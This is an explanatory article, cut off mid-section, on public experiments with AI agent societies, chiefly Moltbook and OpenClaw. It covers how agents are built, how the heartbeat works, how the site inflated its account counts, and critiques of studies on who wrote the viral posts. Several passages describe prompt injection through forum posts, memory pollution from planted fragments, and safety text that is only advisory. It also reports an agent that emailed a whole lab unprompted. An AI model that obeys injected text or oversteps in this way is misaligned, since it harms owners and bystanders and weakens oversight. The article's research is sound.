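# Public experiments with societies of AI agents: what happens, what goes wrong and what they show

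## What is a society of AI agents, and how is a public experiment with one built?

A society of AI agents is a group of AI programs that read and respond to one another over days or longer in a shared setting, such as a forum, a chat server or a simulated town. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can send an email, read the reply and act on it, whereas a chatbot only writes the draft.

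Since 2025, developers and researchers have run such groups as public experiments, meaning trials whose setting, live activity or full record is open to outsiders. The agents have posted, traded, worked on shared tasks and voted on rules. People disagree about what causes the agents' behavior. When an agent writes something strange on a forum, the model may have produced it on its own, the person who set up the agent may have asked for it, the software may have prompted it, or it may be chance. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of what an agent consists of.

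### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw, the software behind most of the agents on the largest of these platforms, is a good example because nearly all of it is readable text. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 and called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot, before giving it its present name in January 2026. It runs on a personal computer or a rented server, connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and sends requests to a language model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another company. The agent's owner is the person who sets it up, writes its instructions and gives it access to accounts and tools.

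Everything around the model is the scaffold: instructions, tools, memory and the schedule on which the agent runs. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by a research group at Northeastern University, lists the main pieces:

- SOUL.md, a file that sets out the agent's personality, values and tone.
- AGENTS.md, an operating manual: when to speak, what to avoid, how to keep notes.
- MEMORY.md and a folder of dated daily notes.
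- Skills. A skill is a file of instructions, often with code, that an agent installs to gain a new ability, such as using a calendar or posting to a particular website.
- The heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals to check for things to do without a human prompt.

Agents need memory files because the model itself retains nothing from one session to the next. An agent's persistent memory is the set of notes that it writes and later reads back, and according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview* there is no hidden store besides these notes. By default, OpenClaw passes at most 12,000 characters of any one file to the model, so the model doesn't see all of a longer memory file. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a trial on the same software in which researchers tried to mislead agents that had real tools, found memory across sessions "fairly unreliable".

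In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an owner's files shape what an agent does. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and varied one layer of the agents' configuration at a time. When only the owner's SOUL.md file differed, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words, for an agent told to speak rarely, to 261 words, for one told to explain things. When only the model differed, the average ranged from 92 to 216 words. The study had one agent in each condition, so it can't show how much two identically configured agents would differ by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference matching the instructions.

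An OpenClaw agent has a personality even if its owner writes nothing, because OpenClaw supplies a default SOUL.md. The version that Wilson and colleagues reproduce opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and later includes an instruction to have opinions. When an OpenClaw agent muses in public about its identity, that opening may be part of the reason.

The scaffold also contains safety text telling the model not to seek power or get around oversight. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes this text as advisory, and nothing in the software enforces it. Hard limits come from separate settings that the owner can turn off, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off area in which the agent's commands run) or a rule that the owner must approve certain commands.

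### One heartbeat on a forum

To join Moltbook, an owner sends the agent a link to a skill file on the forum's website. The agent installs the skill, which tells it to add a regular forum visit to HEARTBEAT.md, its checklist for the timer. The agent then registers an account and sends back a claim link, and the owner confirms ownership with a post on X. After that the visits need no further action from the owner. One cycle goes roughly like this:

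1. The timer fires, every 30 minutes in OpenClaw's standard configuration in spring 2026. The scaffold sends the model a stock message, in the slot where a user's message would normally go, telling it to read the checklist and follow it strictly.
2. The scaffold assembles the prompt. It joins its own instructions, the owner's files, the long-term memory, a list of installed skills and, by default, the conversation so far into one long text.
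3. The agent fetches the forum. The checklist points to a second checklist on Moltbook's server, which the agent downloads and works through. In the version that Wilson and colleagues wrote for their agents, it first looks for replies to its own posts, then requests the 25 newest posts and looks for three of interest. The scaffold adds all of this to the same text and calls the model again.
4. The model chooses an action: a comment, an upvote, a new post, or nothing. Its output is a request to a tool, with the words to publish.
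5. The tool carries out the request. Moltbook may answer with a garbled arithmetic problem, which the agent has five minutes to solve before its comment becomes visible.
6. The agent saves a note, at the least the time of the visit, and goes idle until the timer fires again.

If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code that the scaffold discards, so the owner sees no message. OpenClaw has since replaced the separate heartbeat mechanism with an ordinary scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation still creates a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes by default.

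The timer alone can account for much of the agents' apparent liveliness. Two days after the forum launched, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied out its instructions in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. At that point, agents were instructed to visit every four hours or more. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of the instruction files and found that Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February. The shorter interval is therefore the first explanation to consider for a burst of activity that week.

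Step 3 turns a collection of separate assistants into a society. Within half an hour, a comment that one agent publishes can become part of the text that another agent's model uses to choose its next action. That text also contains instructions from the second agent's owner, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which words it should obey. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent takes it as an instruction.

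If the second agent saves something from the comment to memory, the words come back in later sessions, long after the comment has dropped off the front page. They can also get into the owner's private business. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out that heartbeat visits share a session with the owner's chats and are invisible in the chat window by default. A stranger's post can therefore influence the agent's answer to an owner who never saw the post. The security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Fortune (2026) in the week Moltbook opened, warned of a slower attack in which someone plants several harmless-looking fragments, the agent stores each one, and it later assembles them into a working set of instructions. The company presented this as something the design permits and did not say it had happened on the forum.

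This channel may be limited. OpenClaw lets an owner run each heartbeat in a fresh session, although this was off by default in the spring 2026 version, and later releases keep notes from untrusted sources out of long-term memory. Many agents may also retain very little of what they read. Moltbook's standard instruction is to record only the time of the last check, and an agent that does only this carries almost nothing from one visit to the next. Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, but OpenClaw's design means this is not true in general.

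The forum's operator can influence the agents more directly than any agent on it can. Willison worried about the instruction to fetch a file from the internet and follow it, because whoever owns the site, or breaks into it, can give new instructions to every agent that visits. Moltbook's operators edited those files repeatedly in the first weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that general advice, such as "upvote good posts", had little effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist.

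### Three ways to build the experiment

The open platform is the loosest design. Anyone's agent may join, and the organiser runs only the meeting place. Moltbook is the main example. Its agents belong to thousands of independent owners with their own models and motives, including bad ones, a mix that no laboratory can recruit. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the agents' configuration files are on private machines and can't be accessed from Moltbook. Observers can therefore collect every post, but they can't see the instructions in SOUL.md that produced it.

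A watched group with real tools is much smaller. The organisers set up a handful of agents, give them email accounts, browsers or free use of a computer, and keep the logs. *Agents of Chaos* had this form, and so does AI Village, where agents pursue shared goals in front of an online audience. Because the organisers have records of both the agents' instructions and their behaviour, they can often trace an action back to what prompted it. The drawback is that agents can use real tools to affect real people. According to Bau Lab's page, one of its agents, Mira, started out by cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. That is a mild case, but the recipients hadn't volunteered for it.

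In a simulated town, such as the recent Emergence World, the designers write the whole world, including the places, the rules and the list of things an agent can do. This is useful because they can repeat the experiment with the same streets and rules but a different model. Each complete execution of the experiment from its starting conditions is called a run. One run per model is not enough to compare the models, because they usually generate text with some randomness and small differences compound over days of conversation, so two runs from an identical start can have different outcomes.

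A simulated town is less realistic than a live forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that designers build simulations to elicit social behaviour by giving agents goals, memories and social ties, while an agent on a live forum mostly has a checklist. Friendships between agents in a simulated town are therefore weak evidence that agents would form them elsewhere.

| Design | Realism | Control | Repeatability | Risk to outsiders |
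|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open platform | High: independent owners, live conditions | Low: instructions are private | Very low: the population changes daily | High: agents may hold owners' data and accounts |
| Watched group with real tools | High for the tools, low for the size of the group | Medium: organisers know the set-up, but not what the outside world will do | Low: sent emails and changed websites stay that way | Medium to high: organisers can step in, sometimes late |
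| Simulated town | Low: the designers wrote the world | High | High, if they can pay for many runs | Low, as long as no tool reaches outside |

Researchers can combine these approaches. Wilson and colleagues put agents with known instructions onto an open platform, so they controlled their own agents but not the surroundings. The forum's rate limits stopped some sessions from posting, the forum hid some comments when agents failed arithmetic problems, and the team had to restart some sessions by hand.

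The two middle columns of the table probably matter most for questions about an agent's own judgement. To find out whether the model or the owner's file produced a choice, researchers have to hold one fixed, change the other and repeat the trial. But less controlled designs are hard to replace for studying how agents behave under pressure from strangers, because nobody has a reason to swindle the residents of a sealed town.

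### From simulated towns to live forums

The first of these experiments were set in simulated towns. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien, Cai and colleagues placed 25 agents in a small town and gave each a short written biography. The scaffold kept a record of what each agent had seen, retrieved the entries that seemed recent, important and relevant, and had the model draw broader conclusions from them and plan the agent's day. In the best-known episode, the researchers gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Agents passed the invitation on, and five of the twelve that received it came.

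This became the standard example of emergent behaviour, a group pattern that nobody told the agents to produce and that no single agent shows alone. Wilson and colleagues read the study as showing that rumours and relationships arose mainly from memory and reflection rather than from the starting prompts. That seems fair for how news of the party spread, but the researchers supplied the idea of the party themselves.

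In 2024, the AI company Altera ran a larger experiment, Project Sid, with groups of up to about a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft. The company reported that agents took on different jobs, paid taxes, voted to change the tax rules and spread a parody religion from town to town. Here too, the researchers had introduced the tax system and the first preachers. Both projects used models that are now several generations old, so they are more useful as a source of methods than as a guide to what current agents do. OpenClaw's developers, for example, cite the *Generative Agents* research as an influence on how their software consolidates memories.

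In spring 2025, AI Village took agents out of the sandbox and gave them real computers and a live audience. By the end of the year, anyone willing to install OpenClaw could run a persistent agent. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) recounts that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Park and colleagues could look up what any resident of their town had started with because they had written every biography, whereas on Moltbook each owner wrote and kept that information for their own agent.

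## What happened on Moltbook, and who was speaking?

Matt Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He said that he hadn't written any of the code and that his AI assistant had built the site. He also left most of the moderation to that assistant, Clawd Clawderberg. According to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, a Romanian report based on NBC's coverage, the assistant welcomed newcomers, made announcements and deleted spam without his involvement.

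Moltbook became international news within days, mostly because of posts in which agents seemed to found a religion, invent private languages and turn against people. Humans probably influenced much of this, but the best-known attempt to measure how much, a study of when agents post, has serious problems.

### From launch to Meta's purchase

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) counts over 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours of the forum's launch. By 31 January the forum was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day in more than 2,200 topic communities. Some agents wrote manifestos about the obsolescence of humanity, and one widely shared post urged other agents to create their own encrypted language. The forum's religion, Crustafarianism, was built on lobsters and moulting, a theme already present in OpenClaw's successive names.

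Much of the forum was more mundane. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes the second-most-upvoted post at the time, a complaint in Chinese about context compression, which shortens an agent's record of a conversation when it gets too long. The agent called its forgetfulness embarrassing, said it had registered a second account after forgetting the first, and asked others for advice. Willison found "the expected science fiction slop" alongside useful technical posts, including one in which an agent explained how it had learned to control its owner's Android phone.

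Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently ("takeoff" means a period of very rapid AI progress). He soon changed his mind and called the platform "a dumpster fire". Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity". Willison thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data, though he also took the forum as evidence that agents had become much more capable in recent months. Fortune (2026) quoted him describing Moltbook as his current pick for the project most likely to end in a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after managers ignored safety warnings.

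Some people also had a financial reason to make Moltbook look as startling as possible, because a cryptocurrency token called MOLT launched alongside the forum and rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours. Then, on 31 January, journalists and security researchers revealed that outsiders could read and change the forum's database. The operators took Moltbook offline temporarily and cancelled every agent's login token.

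Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The forum stayed open, but sign-ups nearly stopped. Between 29 April and 6 June, the number of registered agents shown on its front page rose less than 0.3%, from 2,888,068 to 2,895,874. The forum was still accepting posts at the end of July.

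### Why sign-ups are a poor count of agents

At the start of February, Moltbook's front page showed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in the exposed database, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the forum did not limit how fast accounts could be registered, so anyone could create millions with a simple loop. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, claimed to have registered 500,000 accounts with one OpenClaw agent, according to Афиша Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian report from the first days. If so, those accounts made up about a third of the total.

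The ratio of 88 agents to 1 owner is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner runs. A few people who use scripts to register many agents can produce that average while nearly everyone else runs one or two. Some accounts may have no owner, because an agent registers before a person claims it.

Far fewer accounts actually posted or commented. Li found 22,020 that had done so up to 5 February, about 1.4% of the more than 1.6 million agents that the site listed that day, according to Fortune (2026). Not all of the 22,020 were independent of one another, since 31% belonged to groups with nearly identical names, including 167 variants of "coalition_node". Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 active agents in a much larger collection of over 4 million posts.

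Moltbook later began showing a separate count of "human-verified" agents, which was 206,839 on 6 June, or 7% of registrations. Verification appears to mean that an owner has claimed the account through a post on X. Counting only verified agents excludes most of the mass registrations, but verification shows only that an account has a human owner, who may be writing the posts.

Even a count of active accounts can mislead, because activity was so uneven. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's first collection, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were a median of 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person ran all four, although a later analysis of the wording found more variety than would be expected from a single operator. Moltbook also shortened its heartbeat interval on 5 February, so a jump in comments around then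 could reflect the four accounts or the shorter interval, not just enthusiasm among the agents.

### How a person can be behind a post

The most direct way for a person to post as an agent is to write the post themselves. Moltbook's agents post by sending a standard web request, and the forum has no way to detect who or what sent it. The Wired journalist Reece Rogers got in by copying the commands from Moltbook's instructions for agents and running them himself. While the database was exposed, a stranger could also post as someone else's agent or rewrite an existing post. According to Fortune, Nagli said there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

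Some famous posts may never have been on Moltbook. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Stewart traced several of the most viral screenshots and found that they were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

An owner can also tell an agent what to write. If someone types "announce a new religion on Moltbook", the model writes the announcement and the agent posts it, but the idea came from the owner. According to TechRadar, CNBC reported that each interaction appeared to follow from explicit human direction. That can't be true of every interaction, because the heartbeat makes agents visit the forum and post without anyone prompting them.

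An owner's influence is less direct when it comes through the agent's persona. An owner who writes "you are a mystic" in SOUL.md may get mystical posts for weeks without asking for any. Everyday use can also shape what an agent posts. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent that commented in Indonesian and, according to its profile, was used by its owner to remind the family to pray five times a day.

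Moltbook's operators also shaped the posts. In their skill file, they suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today" or start a discussion about life as an agent. Given that wording, it was predictable that agents would write "my human", a phrase many readers found touching or sinister. It appeared in 17% of posts before the outage.

In February Moltbook introduced its garbled arithmetic problems as a reverse CAPTCHA. An ordinary CAPTCHA is meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, whereas a language model can read these lobster-themed problems much faster than a person can. But someone who wants to post by hand can write a script that sends the problem to a model and submits the answer. Passing the test therefore shows that a language model was available when the post went up, but not who wrote it. The test probably stops casual visitors and the simplest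 spam scripts. It also stops some real agents, as Wilson and colleagues found when theirs got the arithmetic wrong.

### Li's timing method

Li looked at when posts appeared rather than at their content. An agent on a heartbeat wakes at fixed intervals, so its posts should be evenly spaced. If a person prompts the agent whenever they like, the spacing should be erratic.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An agent posting about every four hours and one posting about every 30 minutes therefore score the same if their gaps vary by the same proportion.

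Suppose one account leaves gaps of 29, 30, 31 and 30 minutes. The average is 30 minutes and the standard deviation about 0.7, so the coefficient is about 0.02. Another leaves gaps of 2, 3, 240, 5 and 50 minutes. The average is 60 minutes, the standard deviation about 92, and the coefficient about 1.5. Li would classify the first account as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

The version of the study that Li published on 7 February covers 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, and the 12 February version covers 9,838 accounts with at least five.

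| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular: autonomous | 16.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular: autonomous | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular: human-influenced | 27.0% | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular: human-influenced | 9.8% | 16.9% |

The 12 February version of Li's paper classifies 15.3% of accounts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The version from five days earlier gave 26.5% and 36.8%. Li attributes the change to a longer observation period and to leaving comments out of the calculation. Neither version covers most of the forum's authors, since 82% of those in the later collection had posted fewer than five times.

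### Does the timing show who wrote a post?

Regular timing is good evidence of automation, but not necessarily of an agent. A plain script that publishes a stored advertisement every hour, without a language model, would get a near-perfect score, and bots like this do post on Moltbook. Li's figures also suggest that some accounts weren't following the standard heartbeat. The accounts classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, whereas an agent that woke every four hours and posted once per visit would post six times. Some of these accounts may have belonged to agents that woke more often, while others may not have been run by agents at all.

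Irregular timing is even harder to interpret, because a heartbeat determines when an agent looks at the forum, and the agent often posts nothing. If it posts at random on a fixed fraction *p* of its visits, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is the square root of 1 − *p*. An agent that posts on one visit in ten scores about 0.95, near the border of "human-influenced", even if no person has intervened. To score below 0.5 and count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three visits in four. The method therefore mostly recognises autonomous agents that post on nearly every visit.

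Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same statistic to 100 of the most active accounts but interpreted the result the opposite way. They found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 (a coefficient of 0.7 or more), yet concluded that the accounts were automated because the median gap between actions was under four minutes, and often under one. The busiest account had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, faster than any person could type. Very active accounts are unusual, and the measurement included comments, while Li's later version used only posts. The result still shows that irregular timing doesn't prove a human is operating the account.

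The 44-hour outage could also make a regular agent look "human-influenced". An agent that posted exactly every four hours, 20 times before the outage and 20 times after it, would have 38 identical gaps and one long one. The long gap would raise its coefficient to about 1.26, enough to class it as human-influenced. Li removes gaps shorter than a second but describes no correction for the outage, which seems to have affected the results. In short windows after the restart, Li classed 39% to 48% of active accounts as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full fortnight.

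Li had hoped to confirm the method with other signs of human involvement, and in the 7 February version these seemed to support it. Owners had no followers on X for 28.5% of the most irregular accounts, compared with 18.3% of the most regular. Irregular accounts also scored higher on a content measure based on promotion, generic wording and language suggesting a completed task. The relationships were in the expected direction but weak, and timing category accounted for only about 3% of the variation in content scores.

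In the 12 February version both relationships disappeared. Li calls this informative, arguing that timing, content and ownership measure different things. But in the earlier version Li had argued that if timing only picked up random variation, it would have no systematic relationship with content or owners. By that standard the later result counts against the method, though not decisively, because the later content test relied on cruder keyword matching.

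That leaves the outage as the main check. All agents lost their login tokens, so an owner had to step in before any of them could return. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concluded that human-run accounts had come back first. There are several difficulties with this:

- An account that posted before the outage and again straight after it has the long gap in its record, which pushes it towards "irregular" whoever runs it.
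- The 36.9% appears to be left over from the earlier version. In the later one, 54.8% of all accounts are irregular, so the contrast is smaller.
- A quick return shows that an owner was paying attention. The agent may have gone back to its heartbeat immediately afterwards.
- Li also writes, in the same paper, that heartbeat-driven agents resumed "before human operators re-engaged", which is the reverse of the main claim.

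Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the stated start and end times (17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February) are 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February would fit the shorter figure, and according to Wiz's log, its researchers could still change posts just after midnight that day. Li acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous on which to test the method. The paper went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and Li warns that errors may remain.

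The 54.8% figure is therefore not a usable estimate of the share of accounts that people were steering. A proper test would need agents whose owners had logged every prompt, so that researchers could check how often judgments based on timing were correct.

### Who started the viral posts?

Li also searched for the earliest post on each of six themes, classified its author by timing and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage.

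| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share of posts after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Could not classify | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the forum |
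| Secret languages | Could not classify | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li's much-quoted conclusion that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the six accounts that started these themes could be classified, and only about 15% of all classified accounts counted as autonomous. Four classified accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847 to the fourth power is 0.51).

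The fall after the restart doesn't separate the themes very well either. Li argues that posts which depended on human effort faded when owners had to reconnect their agents. But every theme faded, including "my human", a theme Li attributes to the forum's own suggestions. The novelty may also have worn off, and the population changed as 37,130 new authors arrived after the first period. Li's verdict on hostility to humans depended on the fall. Li had classed the theme as mixed on 7 February, then added a rule that a theme was probably human if its share more than halved.

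The search for origins was also rough, because it counted any post containing "existence" as being about consciousness and any post containing "humans are" as hostile. The first match for consciousness was a discussion of error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which may have been unrelated to the posts that later went viral. Li thought this post too sophisticated to come from "an untrained system", but the agents run on trained language models, which produce that kind of essay easily.

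Stewart's tracing of screenshots, Rogers's successful infiltration and the money to be made from attention are better evidence of human involvement than the timing data. They support scepticism about any particular viral post, but they don't show that agents never produce such posts unprompted.

Crustafarianism is an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a person or an agent was behind a post. The first post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", and Li took its absurd humour as a sign of a human author. But according to Афиша Daily, one owner said his agent had invented the religion, built its website and begun preaching while he slept. Neither the humour nor the irregular timing can settle who was responsible. The religion's principles included the sanctity of memory, the heartbeat as prayer and context as consciousness, all of which are based on parts of OpenClaw. An agent would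 already have had that material in its prompt, and an owner who had just spent a weekend installing the software would have known it too. Even if the owner was asleep, he may have written an interest in prophecy into the agent's SOUL.md the day before. To find out, one would need that file and the log of what he had typed.

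## Do agents on an open platform form a society?

Some researchers who downloaded Moltbook's posts in the first weeks concluded that the agents had built governance, economies and a religion within days. Others thought the agents' activity looked like social life but had little of its substance. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) argues for both views, describing an "emergent society" in one part and an "illusion of sociality" in another. The paper covers 27,269 agents, which wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments between 28 January and 5 February.

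The evidence for a society comes mostly from counting the subjects agents wrote about, and the evidence against it comes from tracing who replied to whom, so both sets of findings can be true. Whether the agents changed one another is a separate question that needs its own test.

### Governance, economies and religion by keyword

Zhang and colleagues searched all the posts and comments for keywords in ten categories. They counted 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy and 19,988 of religion. They also found 50 religious communities, including Crustafarianism, which had 153 posts, 51 subscribers, five tenets and a lobster god named Lorb. In their timeline, the language of group identity dominated the first two days. Talk of governance and the economy then grew, reaching shares of 33% and 37% from the fifth day, a phase they call a "stable society".

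These counts show that agents wrote about governance. Governing would require some agents to make a rule that others followed, and the paper describes no such case. The economic count has a similar problem. In the largest coordinated operation that Zhang and colleagues found, the same token-minting message was posted 2,411 times under 136 names, and a keyword search may well count those posts as economic life.

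In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) studied the platform's first three and a half days, with 6,159 active agents, and found identity keywords in 68.1% of unique messages. Such counts are easily inflated. His published keyword list includes "think", "feel" and "being", so even "I think so" counts. Holtz calls the classification exploratory.

The timeline is also weak evidence that a society developed, because a change in who was posting would produce the same curve. By Holtz's count, agents published 44 posts on 28 January, about 400 on 29 January and about 7,400 on 30 January. The identity phase therefore consists of a few hundred posts by the earliest agents, many of them probably introducing themselves. Most of the later posts came from other agents.

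Most of the communities were barely used. In Holtz's data, only 486 of 4,532 had any posts. Zhang and colleagues found that 47.3% of communities fell silent within an hour of being created. Over a longer period, 27 January to 9 March, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, and that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile.

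### Who replies to whom

Researchers treat each agent as a point and draw an arrow from agent A to agent B if A has replied to something B wrote. Reciprocity is the share of arrows with a matching arrow in the opposite direction. If A has replied to B and C, and only B has replied back, two of the three arrows match, so reciprocity is two thirds. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) defines reciprocity as the sum of a_ij × a_ji over all ordered pairs of agents, divided by the sum of a_ij, where a_ij is 1 if agent i has replied to agent j and 0 otherwise.

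Published figures for Moltbook range from about 1% to about 20%. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest.

| Study | Data window | Active accounts | What counts as a tie | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 27,269 | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 4.1% |
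| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 15,083 | Comments on posts only | About 1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | Over 120,000 | Interactions between agents | 3.3% |

Part of this range comes from different definitions. If A comments on B's post and B answers underneath, Price and colleagues record only A's comment, because the data they could download left out replies to comments. They count the tie as mutual only if B also comments on one of A's posts. Only 4,032 of their 15,083 accounts both posted and commented, so most accounts could not have had a mutual tie.

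The same replies give different reciprocity rates depending on whether one counts arrows or pairs of agents. Holtz's 19.7% is the share of arrows that were returned. His network has 70,145 arrows joining 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs, or 10.9%, were mutual. Zhang and colleagues report that 4.1% of 148,273 "unique interaction pairs" were reciprocal. If they counted each pair once regardless of direction, the figure comparable to Holtz's 19.7% would be about 8%.

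The rest of the gap is probably due to growth. In the first days the population was small and a few agents replied to nearly everyone, so some pairs of agents would have replied to each other by chance. Such chance exchanges became rarer as tens of thousands more agents arrived.

All of these figures are below the 30–60% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for human online communities. They also cite 22% for Twitter, but that figure measures follows rather than replies. None of the studies measured a young human forum with the same tools. Hou and Ji come closest to a fair benchmark. They compared Moltbook's network on 2 February (17,417 agents and 161,320 ties) with randomly rewired versions in which every agent kept the same number of incoming and outgoing ties. In a sample of 5,000 agents, patterns with mutual ties were rarer in the real network than in the rewired ones. Unequal activity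 alone therefore doesn't explain why so few replies went both ways.

### How deep conversations go

A comment on a post has a reply depth of 1, a reply to that comment has a depth of 2, and so on. In Holtz's data, the average depth was 1.07 and 93.5% of comments received no reply. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments replied directly to the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of discussions, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post.

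Longer discussions are less often flat. In the October 2026 revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia and two co-authors found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments were completely flat, and that the typical maximum depth was 3. Both results can be true, because the median discussion in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had two commenters, and a discussion with one comment is flat by definition.

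The maximum thread depth a study finds depends on its crawler as much as on the agents. Zhang and colleagues report a maximum of 4 and treat it as the platform's ceiling. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who downloaded 7,243 busy discussions a second time to recover missing replies, found a maximum of 47. Still, discussions in Garcia's data grow much more in width than in depth. Depth grows roughly as the 0.1 power of the number of comments and width as the 1.1 power, so a discussion with ten times as many comments is about 13 times as wide and only a quarter deeper. Holtz cites research in which human Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of 10 or more when a conversation develops.

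Some of the evidence for hollowness is weaker. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat the speed of the first comment, which arrived after a median of 55 seconds, as a sign of automatic responders that don't read. But agents that do read could comment that quickly, because a language model reads a post in seconds and the platform has so many agents. If 15,000 agents, roughly the daily number in early February, each checked the platform every 30 minutes at random times, about eight would arrive every second, so one would nearly always be there when a post went up.

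They also found that the words shared by a comment and the post above it made up only about 3% of all the different words in the two texts. A short comment on a long post scores low on this measure even when it is relevant. Their other test, which used a classifier trained on human debates and social media, is more persuasive. It found no argumentative link between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, and it detected disagreement in 0.01%.

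### Clusters without conversation

Two further measures describe the shape of the whole network. Clustering is the extent to which an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other, as a person's friends often are. Degree assortativity shows whether agents with many contacts tend to deal with others that have many. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that agents with many contacts tend to deal with agents that have few.

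Holtz found an assortativity of −0.210 and an average clustering of 0.470, which looks like a sign of close-knit groups. Two agents in the main network were on average 2.91 steps apart. Hou and Ji also report negative assortativity. They found more clustering than in nearly all the human networks they compared, and more than random rewiring produces.

An invented example shows why none of this requires conversation. Suppose two popular accounts have replied to each other once, or only one has replied to the other. A hundred small accounts comment on both accounts' posts but never on each other's, and nobody answers them. This network contains at most one exchange, yet it is tightly knit by these measures. Each small account has two contacts, who are connected to each other, so its clustering is 1, and the average over all 102 accounts is 0.98. Assortativity is −0.99, and no account is more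 than two steps from any other.

The example also explains why Holtz's average clustering of 0.470 is so much higher than his "global" clustering of 0.043. The global figure is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples (any agent together with two of its contacts). The average weights every agent equally, so it mainly reflects the many small accounts, while the global figure mainly reflects popular accounts because they belong to so many triples. In the invented network the global figure is 0.03. Hou and Ji give the global formula but call it the average, so it isn't clear which of the two they compared with human networks. *MoltGraph* (2026), which defines ties in three other ways, reports a global clustering of 0.39 to 0.49, about ten times Holtz's. A clustering figure for Moltbook is hard to interpret without the definition of a tie and the formula.

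### Heavy tails and what produces them

Agents on an open platform most resemble human communities in how unevenly activity and attention are distributed. A quantity has a heavy tail when extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. In a power law, a common form of heavy tail, the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α makes extreme values more likely.

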